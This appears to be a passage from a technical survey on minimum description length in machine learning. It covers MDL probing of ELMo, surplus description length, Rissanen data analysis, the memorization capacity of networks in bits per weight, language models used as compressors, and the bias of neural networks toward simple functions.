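Voita and Titov present this as another case where code length reveals a difference that accuracy hides, but the table doesn't support this very well. From the trained to the random network, the code grows by a factor of 1.3 to 1.9, and the error rate by a factor of 1.25 to 1.95. A probe with 95.7% accuracy makes almost twice as many mistakes as one with 97.8%, though the two accuracies look close. Coreference on layer 2 is also an exception to the general pattern, since the variational code was shorter for the random network (54.3 kbit) than for the trained one (56.8 kbit). The control tasks are better evidence for the method, because there no rescaling of the accuracy would reveal that the probe had memorized a table.

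### The network's own length

These code lengths are upper bounds on the shortest description of one property for a receiver who already has the representations. They don't include the representations themselves, which take about 31 Gbit for 950,028 words, at 1,024 numbers per word and 32 bits per number. The layer 1 code for the words' tags takes 96 kbit. The receiver could compute the representations from the text and the language model, but then the sender would have to transmit the model.

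A short probe code is therefore little evidence that the network itself has a short description. The random copy of ELMo has matrices that can be regenerated from a seed of a few dozen bits, and they shorten the code for parts of speech from 462 to 294 kbit. Training shortens the code further, to 192 kbit, but the trained weights can't be regenerated from a seed, so the trained network almost certainly has the longer description. In an extreme case, someone could store the correct tag of every word of the corpus in the network and copy it into an unused part of the representation. The probe code would shrink to almost nothing, while the network's description would grow by the length of the list of tags.

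The result for real tags shows that ELMo, which was trained without tags, represents words in a way that lets a rule of few bits recover their parts of speech. Given the representation, this is a real pattern in Dennett's sense. A probe can't determine whether the network's way of computing that representation is close to the shortest one.

### The ranking changes with the amount of data

Voita and Titov's codes were much shorter for layer 1 of ELMo than for layer 0. Whitney, Song and colleagues (2020) objected in *Evaluating representations by the complexity of learning low-loss predictors* that this type of ranking depends on how many labeled examples the researcher has. Accuracy corresponds to the point on the learning curve at n examples, and the prequential code length corresponds to the area under the curve up to n. If the curves for two representations cross, either measure can rank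 one representation higher for small n and the other higher for large n.

In their artificial example, the inputs are strings of 100 binary digits, and the label indicates whether a secret selection of the digits contains an odd number of 1s. One representation is the string itself, and another is a single digit that equals the label 90% of the time. With the single digit, each label takes about 0.47 bits, however many labels there are. With the string, a learner that solves linear equations uses about one bit for each of roughly the first 100 labels and then none, because it has found the selection. After 50 labels, the total is 23 bits with the single digit and 50 with the string. After 1,000 labels, the totals are 469 and about 100.

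Whitney and colleagues then showed that the same thing happens with ELMo, using Voita and Titov's own probe and code. Lengths are in nats.

| Measure | Words | Layer 0 | Layer 1 | Layer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code length | 461 | 885 | 1,009 | 1,018 |
| Code length | 474,838 | 92,400 | 52,600 | 65,500 |
| Surplus, ε = 0.1 | 461 | over 479 | over 529 | over 562 |
| Surplus, ε = 0.1 | 474,838 | over 40,900 | 2,770 | 7,070 |

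Layer 0 had the shortest code with 461 words but by far the longest with 474,838. On MNIST, a compressed representation of 8 numbers per image had the shortest code with 60 examples. With 31,936 examples, the last hidden layer of a network trained on CIFAR-10 had the shortest code, less than half as long as the compressed representation's.

The last two rows of the table show their alternative, surplus description length (SDL). The researcher first chooses a loss ε that counts as solving the task. If L(i) is the expected loss on new examples after training on i examples, then

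SDL = Σ max(0, L(i) − ε),

where the sum runs over all i from 1 to infinity. On a plot, this is the area between the learning curve and a horizontal line at height ε. Once the curve has dropped below the line for good, further examples add nothing, so SDL doesn't depend on the size of the dataset. The ordinary code keeps growing for as long as the labels are at all unpredictable. If the data run out before the curve reaches the line, the method reports only a lower bound, which is why every entry for 461 words says "over". Whitney and colleagues also propose a simpler measure, the number of examples needed to reach ε. For layer 1 it was about 238,000 words.

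However, SDL replaces the arbitrary choice of n with an arbitrary choice of ε. In the example with binary strings, the single digit is the better representation at ε = 0.5 bits, because its SDL is about zero and the string's is about 50 bits. At ε = 0.1 bits, the string is better. Its SDL is about 90 bits, while the digit's is infinite because its loss never falls below 0.47. Still, researchers have to state ε openly, while they often don't choose the size of a dataset deliberately. Whitney and colleagues recommend training a large model on the raw data and using its loss as ε, which guarantees that the target is attainable. They acknowledge that SDL still depends on the probe and its training algorithm.

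Donoway and colleagues raise a practical objection to the original form of SDL, which sets ε to the lowest loss that any model in the class can reach. This loss is usually unknown, and computing the sum takes practically unlimited data. Their excess description length uses the final test loss instead, which avoids both problems but makes the result depend on the size of the dataset again.

### Rissanen data analysis

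The same code can compare two versions of a dataset while the learner stays fixed. Perez, Kiela and Cho (2021) use it this way in *Rissanen Data Analysis* to test which abilities help to solve a task. They add a hint to the inputs, such as the answer to a simpler question, and call the hint useful if it shortens the code for the labels. They send the labels in nine blocks, the first containing 64 labels, and average over five random seeds. In many of their experiments, the sender can also switch between ten models, so the result depends less on one architecture.

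They first tested the method on CLEVR, a set of artificial images with questions such as whether there are more cubes than spheres. Giving the network the number of cubes and the number of spheres shortened the code, as expected. On HotpotQA, where each question draws on two Wikipedia paragraphs, marking the relevant paragraphs also shortened it. The learning curves showed that these hints saved the most bits at moderate losses and fewer once the model had enough data to do well without them. Earlier studies had measured at that later stage, which may explain why researchers disagreed about whether the hints help.

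Perez and colleagues also measured how removing information, such as word order, changes the length of the code. On MNLI, where a model has to decide whether one sentence follows from another, the code for the labels was 50% as long as a baseline code that uses only how common each label is. With the words in random order, it was 75% as long. On CoLA, a test of whether sentences are grammatical, the models couldn't compress the labels at all without word order. Other researchers, who had shuffled the words only after training, had claimed that models hardly use word order on these tasks.

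Perez and colleagues describe the result as an intrinsic property of the dataset, an estimate of the length of the shortest program that produces the labels. I think this claims too much, because the measured lengths are upper bounds, and the difference between two upper bounds can be far from the difference between the true lengths. On HotpotQA, the hints saved fewer bits for a pretrained model than for the same architecture trained from scratch, although the dataset was the same. If a short program could compute a hint from the input, the hint can shorten the shortest description by at most the length of that program. It may save a network far more, because the network would otherwise have to learn the computation from examples. The method therefore measures how useful a hint is to a particular type of learner, and Perez and colleagues compare lengths only under the same learning algorithm.

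*Causality for Natural Language Processing* (2025) extends the online code from classification to translation. It compares the number of bits needed to encode a text and then its translation given the text with the number needed to encode them in the reverse order. For Kolmogorov complexity, the two totals are equal up to a small term, so a clear difference would have to come from the models or how they learn.

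### Recent uses

Researchers still use description length for probing, mostly in the online version. *Probing Subphonemes in Morphology Models* (2025) measures how well models encode features of speech sounds, and divides the uniform code length by the online code length to compare languages with datasets of different sizes. *Gender Encoding Patterns in Pretrained Language Model Representations* (2025) uses the online code to probe for gender information. *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models* (2025) uses an MDL probe to score explanations that mark parts of a model's input, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes the same probe.

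*Preliminary Insights in Chronos Frequency Data Understanding and Reconstruction* (2026) extends the method from language to Chronos, a pretrained model for forecasting time series. It combines Bornschein and colleagues' continuous training with control tasks. By its criterion, a good probe should compress the real labels but not the control labels, whose code should be at least as long as the uniform code. Voita and Titov's control codes would fail this test. The longest in their main experiment, 717 kbit, is a seventh as long as the uniform code, because the probe needs to learn a frequent word's random tag only once. The criterion works only if the control labels have no such repetition. The paper also notes that a probe shows only a correlation, so the model may not use the property the probe finds.

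Later papers also use control tasks, often without measuring code length. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) reuses Hewitt and Liang's method for part-of-speech tags. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) adapts it to the language models LLaMA 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. Its probes predict which internal states from a model's chain of thought will recover the right answer when researchers insert them into another run. States from early in the chain succeed more often, so a probe could score well just by recognizing the position. One control therefore shuffles the real labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes at the layers studied beat this control on AUROC, the probability that a probe ranks a random success above a random failure. The average margin was 0.284 for LLaMA and 0.263 for Qwen, which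 means that the probes detect something beyond position.

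## Memorization measured in bits, from random labels to language models

A probe with enough weights can memorize random tags, and so can a whole image network. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016), Zhang, Bengio and colleagues replaced the label of every CIFAR-10 training image with a random class, then trained standard networks with the same settings as for the true labels. The table shows their runs without weight decay or data augmentation (training on altered copies of the images).

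| Network | Weights | Training accuracy, random labels | Test accuracy, random labels | Test accuracy, true labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | 1,649,402 | 100% | 9.8% | 85.8% |
| AlexNet | 1,387,786 | 99.8% | 9.9% | 76.1% |
| Three hidden layers of 512 units | 1,735,178 | 100% | 10.5% | 52.4% |
| One hidden layer of 512 units | 1,209,866 | 99.3% | 10.6% | 50.5% |

On ImageNet, a larger network fitted 95.2% of more than a million random labels. Training took longer on random labels than on true ones, but only by a small constant factor. When Zhang and colleagues randomized only some of the labels, the networks still fitted every label, and the test error rose steadily with the share of random labels.

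*Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) explains why the experiment contradicts a classical view that networks do well on new images because they can express only fairly simple functions. A network limited to simple functions would make many mistakes on randomly labeled training images, but these networks made almost none. Weight decay and data augmentation don't explain the good performance on new images either, since turning both off lowered Inception's test accuracy on true labels only from 89% to 86%.

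Zhang and colleagues also proved that a network with one hidden layer and 2n + d weights can fit any labels for n inputs of d numbers each. The network uses d weights to turn each input into a single number. The hidden layer has n units, and each unit outputs zero until this number passes its own threshold. With one threshold just below each input's number, the input with the smallest number activates one unit, the next activates two, and so on, so the n output weights can be worked out one after another. For CIFAR-10 this takes about 103,000 weights, or 3.3 Mbit at 32 bits each, which is twenty times the length of the list of labels.

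### Random labels have no short description

The shortest description of random labels is almost always the plain list. Blier and Ollivier prove this by counting. The 60,000 images of MNIST have 10^60,000 possible labelings, so a list takes 199 kbit. There are only enough short programs to describe a tiny fraction of these labelings. The chance that any code at all saves more than δ + 1 bits is at most 2^(−δ), even if the code uses the images.

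Most measured description lengths are upper bounds, but random labels give a lower bound. If a network fits them, a receiver can recover the labels from the images, the weights and a short program that runs the network, so no code can describe the weights in many fewer bits than the labels take. For the Inception network in the table, this bound is about 166 kbit, or 0.1 bits per weight. For ImageNet it is about 11.8 Mbit, after subtracting the bits needed to correct the 4.8% of labels the network gets wrong.

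Fitting random labels therefore doesn't shorten the total description. Each bit saved on the labels takes at least one bit in the weights, and practical codes for weights use more. The prequential regret of a learner that fits random labels is also at least the length of the label list in bits. The MDL solution is a network that has learned nothing, with the labels encoded by the uniform code.

Blier and Ollivier found this in practice. They took a network with three hidden layers of 200 units, which can fit random MNIST labels with ordinary training, and trained it to minimize the variational code length instead. With random labels, the total length settled at that of the uniform code, and the part for the weights fell to zero. With true labels, the total fell well below the uniform code length, and the weights accounted for about half of it.

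They conclude that no learning occurs on fake labels. This is true of the network they trained with the variational objective, but not of the same network after ordinary training. If the ordinarily trained network fits all the labels, its roughly 239,000 weights must hold about 199 kbit of information. Ordinary training minimizes only the bits for the labels, however many bits this adds to the weights.

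### Rare examples

On real data, a model that doesn't memorize can be less accurate. *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (Feldman, 2019) models each class as a mixture of subpopulations, such as photos of one bird species from one angle. A few subpopulations are common and many are rare, so a typical dataset contains many singletons, examples that are the only one from their subpopulation. Some singletons are outliers that will hardly ever appear again. Others come from subpopulations with a frequency of around 1 in n, where n is the size of the dataset, and together these subpopulations make up a substantial share of new examples. A learner that has seen only one example can't tell which kind it is, so the most accurate strategy is to memorize the labels of all the singletons.

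Feldman defines the memorization of a label as the probability that the learner predicts it correctly after training on the whole dataset, minus the same probability after training without that example. The average memorization over the dataset equals the expected gap between training and test accuracy. Inception's gap is about 14 percentage points on true labels and 90 on random ones, so its average memorization is about 0.14 and 0.9, respectively.

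The main theorem, for correctly labeled data, gives the cost of not memorizing:

error ≥ lowest possible error + τ · (expected number of singletons that the learner gets wrong).

Here τ is the expected frequency of a subpopulation that has appeared exactly once. In Feldman's example, the learner sees 50,000 examples from 50,000 subpopulations whose frequencies follow a Zipf distribution, so the i-th most common has a frequency proportional to 1/i. Then τ is about 0.47/n, and about 17% of the examples are singletons. A learner that doesn't fit the singletons has an error about 7 percentage points above the optimum. The optimal error is about 15% for ten equally common classes.

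Whether an MDL learner would memorize the singletons depends on the code. Suppose no subpopulation's label can be predicted from the others. The 50,000 examples contain about 12,700 subpopulations, of which about 8,500 appear once and 4,200 more than once. The learner can store all 12,700 labels in a table, which takes 42 kbit at 3.32 bits each, or it can store only the 4,200 repeated ones in 14 kbit and send the singletons' labels separately in another 28 kbit. The total is 42 kbit either way, compared with 166 kbit for the uniform code. If storing a label in the weights takes even slightly more bits than sending it, which is likely in a neural network, the two-part code favors the learner that doesn't memorize the singletons, which is the less accurate one.

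The prequential code is shorter when the learner memorizes. A learner that stores each subpopulation's label at the first example uses 3.32 bits per subpopulation, again 42 kbit in total. A learner that stores the label only at the second example uses those bits twice for each of the 4,200 repeated subpopulations, for a total of 56 kbit. Memorizing singletons helps because some of them will appear again, and it isn't yet possible to predict which.

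Memorizing is less useful when labels are noisy, but it can still help. Memorizing a wrong label on a common type of image is harmful, because the other examples reveal the right one. Feldman shows that memorizing a singleton's observed label still helps if that label is more likely than any other to be correct.

As evidence, he cites networks trained with differential privacy, which adds noise so that no single example has much influence on the result. They reached 98% accuracy on MNIST and 82.7% on SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers, compared with 99.2% and 92.8% without it. But the noise probably also makes common patterns harder to learn, so rare examples may explain only part of the difference. *An Empirical Study of Memorization in NLP* (2022) claims to be the first test of the theory on language tasks. The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular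 Long-Tail* (2025) reports support from both images and language, but considers it unclear how closely the theoretical settings resemble typical datasets. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) goes further than Feldman and argues that a model can also combine rare examples it has memorized.

### How much a weight can hold

The networks in these experiments had far more weights than they needed to store the labels. In *How much do language models memorize?* (2025), Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues looked for the limit of what a model can store by training Transformers on random text. Each sequence had 64 tokens drawn uniformly from a vocabulary of 2,048, so a token takes 11 bits under the uniform code and a sequence takes 704. Random text has no pattern that could shorten this on average, so if a trained model encodes a sequence in 300 bits, its weights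 hold the other 404.

They trained each model on datasets of increasing size and added up the bits. The models memorized small datasets completely. As the datasets grew, the total stopped rising at a level roughly proportional to the number of weights. This limit averaged 3.5 bits per weight for models trained with 16-bit numbers and 3.8 with 32-bit numbers, so doubling the precision added little capacity. A model with 6.86 million weights memorized 25.1 Mbit, equivalent to about 36,000 complete sequences. By the counting argument, no code could describe that model's weights in much less than 25.1 Mbit.

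The measured limit depends partly on how long training lasts. In one series of runs, models memorized about 3.6 million bits on most datasets, but only 2.95 and 1.98 million on the two largest, which had 4 and 8 million sequences. Morris and colleagues expected those two totals to rise with more training, so the measured capacity is a lower bound on what the weights could hold.

In real text a model can also save bits by learning the language. To separate the two, Morris and colleagues compared each model with a reference model trained on much more text. The memorized part of a sequence is

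max(0, log2 p_model(x) − log2 p_reference(x)),

the number of bits by which the model encodes the sequence better than the reference does. On FineWeb, a collection of web text, this amount first rose with the size of the dataset and then fell. The loss on new text rose as the dataset approached the model's capacity and dropped quickly once the dataset exceeded it. Morris and colleagues suggest that a model without room for individual examples has to share information between them, which leads to generalization.

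With enough training data, the models completed training passages no more often than unseen ones. Their remaining successes therefore came from predicting the language well.

But models don't always memorize until they are full. Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, used the same approach on small Transformers and found a capacity of about 0.785 bits per weight. On modular division, some models with more than enough capacity to store the training set generalized immediately, without a memorization phase, so Morris and colleagues' explanation must be incomplete.

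### Why the estimates differ

Other measurements use different data and different definitions of success. Nguyen, Norman and Reddy (2026), in *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers*, trained transformers on 100,000 random 100-bit sequences, some shown far more often than others. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) measures memorization by adapters for pretrained models. Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, trained transformers on random facts, each linking a subject and a relation to an object.

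| Source | Memorized data | Bits per weight |
|---|---|---|
| Morris and colleagues | Random tokens | 3.5 to 3.8 |
| Basareh and colleagues | Random facts | 2.04 to 2.19 for larger datasets |
| *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* | Random tokens, in an adapter | At least 2.00 |
| Song and Ye | Random labels | 0.785 |
| Nguyen and colleagues | Random binary sequences | 0.5 to 1 |

Allen-Zhu and Li, who used invented biographies, also found about 2 bits per weight when each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, but only 1 bit when each fact appeared 100 times. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026), which estimates the size of models from the facts they can recall, uses a range of 2 to 4 bits per weight.

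Some of the spread comes from how researchers count. Nguyen and colleagues credit a sequence with 100 bits once the model predicts 90% of its digits correctly, but predictions at exactly 90% accuracy save only about 53 bits. The adapter study does the opposite and counts nothing for any sequence that still takes more than 704 bits. Because it was trained on real text, a pretrained model initially needs more than that for random tokens. Qwen2.5-0.5B, for example, starts at 1,068 bits per sequence. On the largest dataset, training brought this down to about 840 bits for sequences the model had never seen, but no training sequence fell below 704, so the measured storage was zero.

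Nguyen and colleagues also found that networks learn how to memorize. After 40,000 training steps they replaced all the sequences with new random ones. Accuracy fell to chance but recovered much faster than it had first risen, and their largest one-layer model, with 57 million weights, learned some new sequences after seeing them once. They attribute this partly to the attention heads, which summarize a sequence in a way that is useful for any set, while the later layers store the particular set. When they put the old later layers back into the retrained model, its accuracy on the old sequences was above chance. Some of the information in the weights is therefore about storing sequences in general, and the capacity figures don't include it.

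Basareh and colleagues dispute the idea that capacity is proportional to the number of weights. They searched for the narrowest one-layer Transformer that could memorize N facts perfectly, tuning the training settings for each size. The required width d, the length of the list of numbers that represents each token, grew only with the logarithm of N:

d ≈ 2.756 ln(N + 80.6) − 10.09.

Basareh and colleagues attribute the proportional relationship in earlier work to limited tuning and short training. But the formula leaves out most of the weights. With 49,920 facts about 16,640 entities, the required width was 19 and the layer had 4,617 weights. Each fact takes 14 bits, so the dataset has about 700 kbit, or 152 bits for each of those weights, far more than a 32-bit number can hold. The rest must be in the embedding table, which stores 19 numbers for each entity and relation, about 316,000 in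 total. Including these gives 2.2 bits per weight, and they report that this ratio levels off for larger datasets.

About √N weights, up to logarithmic factors, are provably enough to memorize N facts. If every fact has a yes-or-no answer, each weight then has to hold about √N bits. For a million facts that is about 1,000 bits per weight, so the proof requires far more precision than the weights networks use.

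Tuning also affected whether the same architecture used regularities in the data. Some of the datasets had symmetric relations, where "A is a sibling of B" implies "B is a sibling of A", so a short description needs only half of the facts. When Basareh and colleagues tuned only the learning rate and batch size, these datasets needed models just as wide as random facts did. When they also tuned weight decay and the learning-rate schedule, the structured datasets fitted into narrower models from 360 facts upward.

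### Language models as text compressors

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, so it can compress text. Arithmetic coding, which dates from the 1970s, does this with almost no waste. It starts with the interval from 0 to 1 and divides it among the possible first tokens in proportion to their probabilities. It keeps the part for the actual token, divides that part among the possible second tokens, and continues to the end of the text. The width of the last interval is the product of the probabilities the model gave to the actual tokens. A binary number that identifies this interval takes about −log2(width) bits, which is the model's total loss on the text, measured in bits.

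In *Language Modeling Is Compression* (2023), Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues applied this to models including Meta's Llama 2 and DeepMind's Chinchilla. Their main text was enwik9, the first gigabyte of a 2006 copy of the English Wikipedia. The table gives compressed sizes as a percentage of the original. They counted 16 bits for each weight.

| Compressor | enwik9, text only | enwik9, with weights | Random data, without weights |
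|---|---|---|---|
| gzip | 32.3% | 32.3% | 100.0% |
| LZMA2 | 23.0% | 23.0% | 100.0% |
| Transformer, 3.2 million weights | 17.0% | 17.7% | 224.0% |
| Llama 2, 7 billion weights | 8.9% | 1,408.9% | 103.2% |
| Chinchilla, 70 billion weights | 8.3% | 14,008.3% | 100.8% |

If the weights aren't counted, the large models are by far the best compressors. Chinchilla, though trained mainly on text, compressed grayscale image patches to 48.0% of their size (43.4% in the paper's abstract), compared with 58.5% for PNG. Counting the weights reverses the result, because Llama 2's weights take 14 GB and the text only 1 GB. Ordinary file compressors hardly shrink the weights, since gzip reduced those of a smaller Transformer only to 92% of their size.

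The small Transformer compresses enwik9 better than LZMA2 does, even when the size of its weights is included. Delétang and colleagues trained it on the first tenth of enwik9. A two-part code allows training on the data being compressed because the weights are sent to the receiver as part of the code. Blier and Ollivier's image classifiers, by contrast, failed to compress their labels when their weights were sent directly.

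The later *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* (2024) also used pretrained models to compress outside texts, which assumes that the sender and receiver both already have the weights. *Towards Optimal Learning of Language Models* (2024) describes a prequential code for text, in which the sender transmits the training program instead of the weights. The code's length is the length of the program plus the total loss over a single pass through the corpus.

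### Weight bits and corpus bits

Enwik9 is one gigabyte of text, a small fraction of what a language model trains on. For text that Llama 2 compresses as well as enwik9, its 14 GB of weights plus the compressed text would be smaller than the original once there was more than about 15 GB of it. Beating LZMA2 would take about 100 GB.

Training corpora are much larger than that. Llama 3 8B has 8 billion weights and trained on 15 trillion tokens, according to Morris and colleagues. At four bytes per token, a common rule of thumb for English, the corpus is about 60 TB, or 480 Tbit. Llama 2's 8.9% compression rate on Wikipedia can serve as a rough stand-in for the loss.

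| Quantity | Length in Tbit |
|---|---|
| Corpus as plain text | 480 |
| Corpus at LZMA2's rate | 110 |
| Corpus encoded with the model | 43 |
| Weights at 16 bits each | 0.13 |
| Most that the weights could hold at 3.6 bits each | 0.03 |

The weights take up about 0.3% of the total bits. Even if the model needed twice as many bits for its real corpus, much of which is unlike Wikipedia, the total would still be well below LZMA2's. By Dennett's criterion, the model has found a real pattern in the text, and even the crudest code for its weights is short enough to show this. Image classifiers needed more careful codes because their labels contain so few bits.

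With corpora this large, the MDL principle favors bigger models. Delétang and colleagues showed with small Transformers that the best model size grows with the dataset. The table makes the same comparison at a larger scale, using their figures for three sizes of Chinchilla. It gives the total size in GB of the weights and the compressed text, assuming the models compress any text as well as enwik9.

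| Text | 1 billion weights | 7 billion weights | 70 billion weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 TB | 115 | 116 | 223 |
| 3 TB | 341 | 320 | 389 |
| 10 TB | 1,132 | 1,034 | 970 |
| 60 TB | 6,782 | 6,134 | 5,120 |

On 60 TB of data, the largest model saves about 1 TB compared with the next largest, although its weights take 126 GB more. A short total description therefore doesn't require a small network. It is also little evidence about whether the weights are close to their own shortest description, because at this scale they barely affect the total.

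The assumption about compression rates is the weak point, because Chinchilla's training data included Wikipedia. At 3.6 bits per weight, a model with 7 billion weights could store 3.1 GB, more than all of enwik9. Some of the low rates may therefore come from memorized articles, in which case they would be higher on text the models hadn't seen.

At 3.6 bits per weight, Llama 3 8B could store at most about 1/1,500 of its encoded corpus, so it can't have memorized most of its training data. It could still store some passages completely. Nguyen and colleagues cite reports that commercial models reproduce much of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* when given its first few words. They also cite measurements in which memorization increased with the number of copies of a passage in the training data.

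A short description would include such passages too. At the rate assumed above, a passage of 64 tokens takes about 180 bits. If it appears 100 times in the corpus, encoding every copy takes about 18,000 bits, while storing it once and referring back to it takes little more than 180. Storing a passage that appears only once saves nothing, as with the labels of Feldman's singletons.

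## Why gradient descent favors simple functions, and how far

Ordinary training does not penalize the number of bits in the weights, and when the labels are random, the network memorizes every label. With real labels, the same networks often learn functions with a much shorter description than the full list of labels.

A yes-or-no function of seven yes-or-no variables gives an answer for each of 128 possible inputs, so there are 2^128 such functions. Suppose a network trains on 64 of the inputs until it gets them all right. About 2 × 10^19 functions agree with those 64 answers, and picking one of them at random would do no better on average than guessing on the other 64 inputs. Networks do much better than this when the answers follow a simple pattern, so the architecture, the training algorithm or both must favor some of these functions over others.

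### From random weights to random functions

A fixed architecture turns every setting of the weights into some function. Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, call this correspondence the parameter-function map. Many settings lead to the same function. Someone who draws all the weights at random, for example from a Gaussian distribution, therefore also draws a function at random. The probability P(f) of drawing the function f is the share of weight settings that compute it. Valle Pérez and colleagues argue that

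P(f) ≤ 2^(−aK(f) + b),

where K(f) is an estimate of the function's Kolmogorov complexity, and the constants a and b depend on the architecture but not on f.

The bound comes from the link between probabilities and code lengths. Someone who knows the architecture and the weight distribution could, in principle, compute P(f) for every function by going through all the weight settings, then build a code in which f takes −log2 P(f) bits. A program that contains a description of the network and the codeword for f can then print f. The Kolmogorov complexity of f is therefore at most −log2 P(f) plus the bits needed to describe the network, which rearranges to the bound with a = 1. For example, a function that comes up once in a million random draws can be described in about 20 bits beyond those for the network.

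This argument shows that likely functions must be simple, but not that simple functions must be likely. An architecture that produced all functions equally often would also satisfy the bound, and Valle Pérez and colleagues acknowledge that the theory doesn't prove that a map is biased. The argument also requires the network's description to be short compared with the descriptions of the functions. With seven inputs, a plain list of a function's answers takes only 128 bits, and a program that describes the network probably takes more, so the case for small networks depends on experiments.

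### Counting functions

Valle Pérez and colleagues used a network with seven inputs, two hidden layers of 40 units and one output, about 2,000 weights. They sampled up to 10 billion random settings of the weights and counted how often each function came up. If all 2^128 functions were equally likely, no function would be likely to appear twice. Instead, the frequencies followed Zipf's law. The r-th most common function had a probability of about 1/(88.7r), so the most common one made up about 1.1% of the samples.

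All of the common functions had a low Lempel–Ziv complexity, which counts the new patterns that appear as one reads through the list of answers. A function's probability also fell as the size of its smallest logical formula grew. The distribution chosen for the weights made very little difference. Valle Pérez and colleagues estimate that the probabilities span 39 orders of magnitude, but they get this figure by extending Zipf's law far beyond the data, since 10 billion draws can reveal only about ten orders of magnitude.

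A preference for simple functions doesn't by itself make a random network likely to compute a simple one, because there are so many more complex functions. About 2^K functions have a complexity of K bits. If each has a probability of 2^(−K), the two factors cancel, and a random network is as likely to compute a function of 100 bits as one of 50. If each has a probability of 2^(−0.8K), the network is about 1,000 times as likely to compute a function of 100 bits as one of 50, even though each 50-bit function is far more likely than each 100-bit one.

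In *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) tested how much the exact strength of the preference for simplicity matters. They used tanh networks with ten layers of 40 units, in which a wider spread of the random weights weakens the preference. When the weights had a standard deviation of 1, random networks computed functions of every level of complexity about equally often, as the cancellation predicts. At a standard deviation of 8, the simplest functions were still about 10^25 times as likely as the average function, but random networks nearly always computed complex ones.

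They then trained both versions on 64 of the 128 inputs. On simple targets, the version with the wider spread made far more errors on the remaining inputs, and it usually learned functions more complex than the target. The version with the narrower spread usually learned functions simpler than the target. On very complex targets, both versions did badly.

The cancellation also gives the preference a connection to MDL. Suppose that the 64 training answers follow a rule of 30 bits. A random network implements this rule with a probability of about 2^(−30). The complex functions together have a large share of the probability, but they fit 64 answers only by luck, which happens about once in 2^64 cases. Among random networks that fit the training data, the rule is therefore about 2^34 times as common as the lucky functions. If the rule took 100 bits, the lucky functions would be more common. Under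 the two-part code, a rule is likewise worth sending only if it takes fewer bits than the answers it explains. (The comparison ignores functions that are partly right.)

Mingard and colleagues used a more careful version of this calculation to predict how complex trained networks would be. They multiplied the probability that a random network has complexity K by (1 − ε)^m, the chance that a function with error rate ε fits m random training examples. They took ε from the best functions of that complexity. The predictions matched the main trends in 1,000 training runs for several targets and training set sizes. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, a wider spread of initial weights also gave more complex random networks and higher test errors, but those networks are too large for the full calculation.

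### How short a code random weights give

The same probabilities yield a code for real labels. If P(U) is the probability that random weights give the right answer on every training example, then −log2 P(U) is the Bayesian code length of the labels, with each weight setting predicting its answers with certainty. Valle Pérez and colleagues put P(U) into a bound on the error ε that random weights make on new examples if they fit all m training examples:

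−ln(1 − ε) ≤ [ln(1/P(U)) + ln(2m/δ)] / (m − 1).

They estimated P(U) for 10,000 images, with the ten classes merged into two. The last column gives the code lengths implied by their bounds, compared with 1 bit per label for the uniform code.

| Network and data | Test error after training | Bound | Implied bits per label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional, MNIST | 2.3% | 13.4% | 0.21 |
| Fully connected, MNIST | 3.1% | 16.9% | 0.27 |
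| Convolutional, CIFAR-10 | 32.0% | 48.5% | 0.96 |
| Fully connected, CIFAR-10 | 34.1% | 51.8% | 1.05 |

Random weights therefore compress the MNIST labels to about a quarter of their length, but hardly compress the CIFAR-10 labels at all. These lengths are rough, because the estimates treat the networks as infinitely wide and make a further approximation. Blier and Ollivier's prequential code, which uses trained networks, compressed the CIFAR-10 labels to 27% of the length of the uniform code. The comparison is loose because they had a better architecture, more images and ten classes, but the gap is large enough that gradient descent could be contributing something that random weights don't.

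### Does the preference come from the optimizer?

Many researchers believe that neural networks generalize well because gradient-based training has an implicit bias toward solutions that do, a view described in the survey *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (2022). For certain combinations of optimizer and loss, researchers have proved that training favors weights with a small norm, matrices of low rank, or boundaries far from the training examples. The rival view, the volume hypothesis, is that weight settings that generalize well take up most of the volume among those that fit the data, so almost any method of finding a fit would find one that generalizes well.

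The most direct test compares the functions that training finds with those that random sampling would find. For one Boolean target, Valle Pérez and colleagues estimated how likely each method was to find individual functions and found that the two estimates agreed closely, with some scatter. They trained with two variants of stochastic gradient descent because the plain version never fitted the training set perfectly on this task. They called the result promising but said the question needed much more work.

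Mingard and colleagues also found close agreement, but they claim only to explain why large networks generalize at all. They treat why one trained network does better than another as a separate question, where the optimizer may matter a great deal, particularly because it lets networks learn new features. Their experiment with wider initial weights doesn't separate the two explanations, because the spread of the weights determines both what random sampling finds and where gradient descent starts.

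Other researchers don't use gradient descent at all. In "guess and check", they draw random weights until a setting fits the training data. This works only for tiny problems, since a network needs about a million draws to fit 20 binary labels by luck. *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues, 2025) describes two experimental studies with conflicting results. Chiang and colleagues found that guess and check generalized about as well as gradient descent and improved as networks became wider. Peleg and Hein identified confounding factors in that experiment, and in their own, guess and check did worse than gradient descent, especially for wide networks.

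Alexander and colleagues then studied the recovery of a hidden matrix from a few measurements, a problem simple enough for proofs. The matrix has low rank, so it has a short description. For example, a 100 × 100 matrix has 10,000 entries, but one of rank 1 is the product of a column and a row and can be specified with only 199 numbers. The learner represents its guess as a product of several matrices, which play the role of a network's layers.

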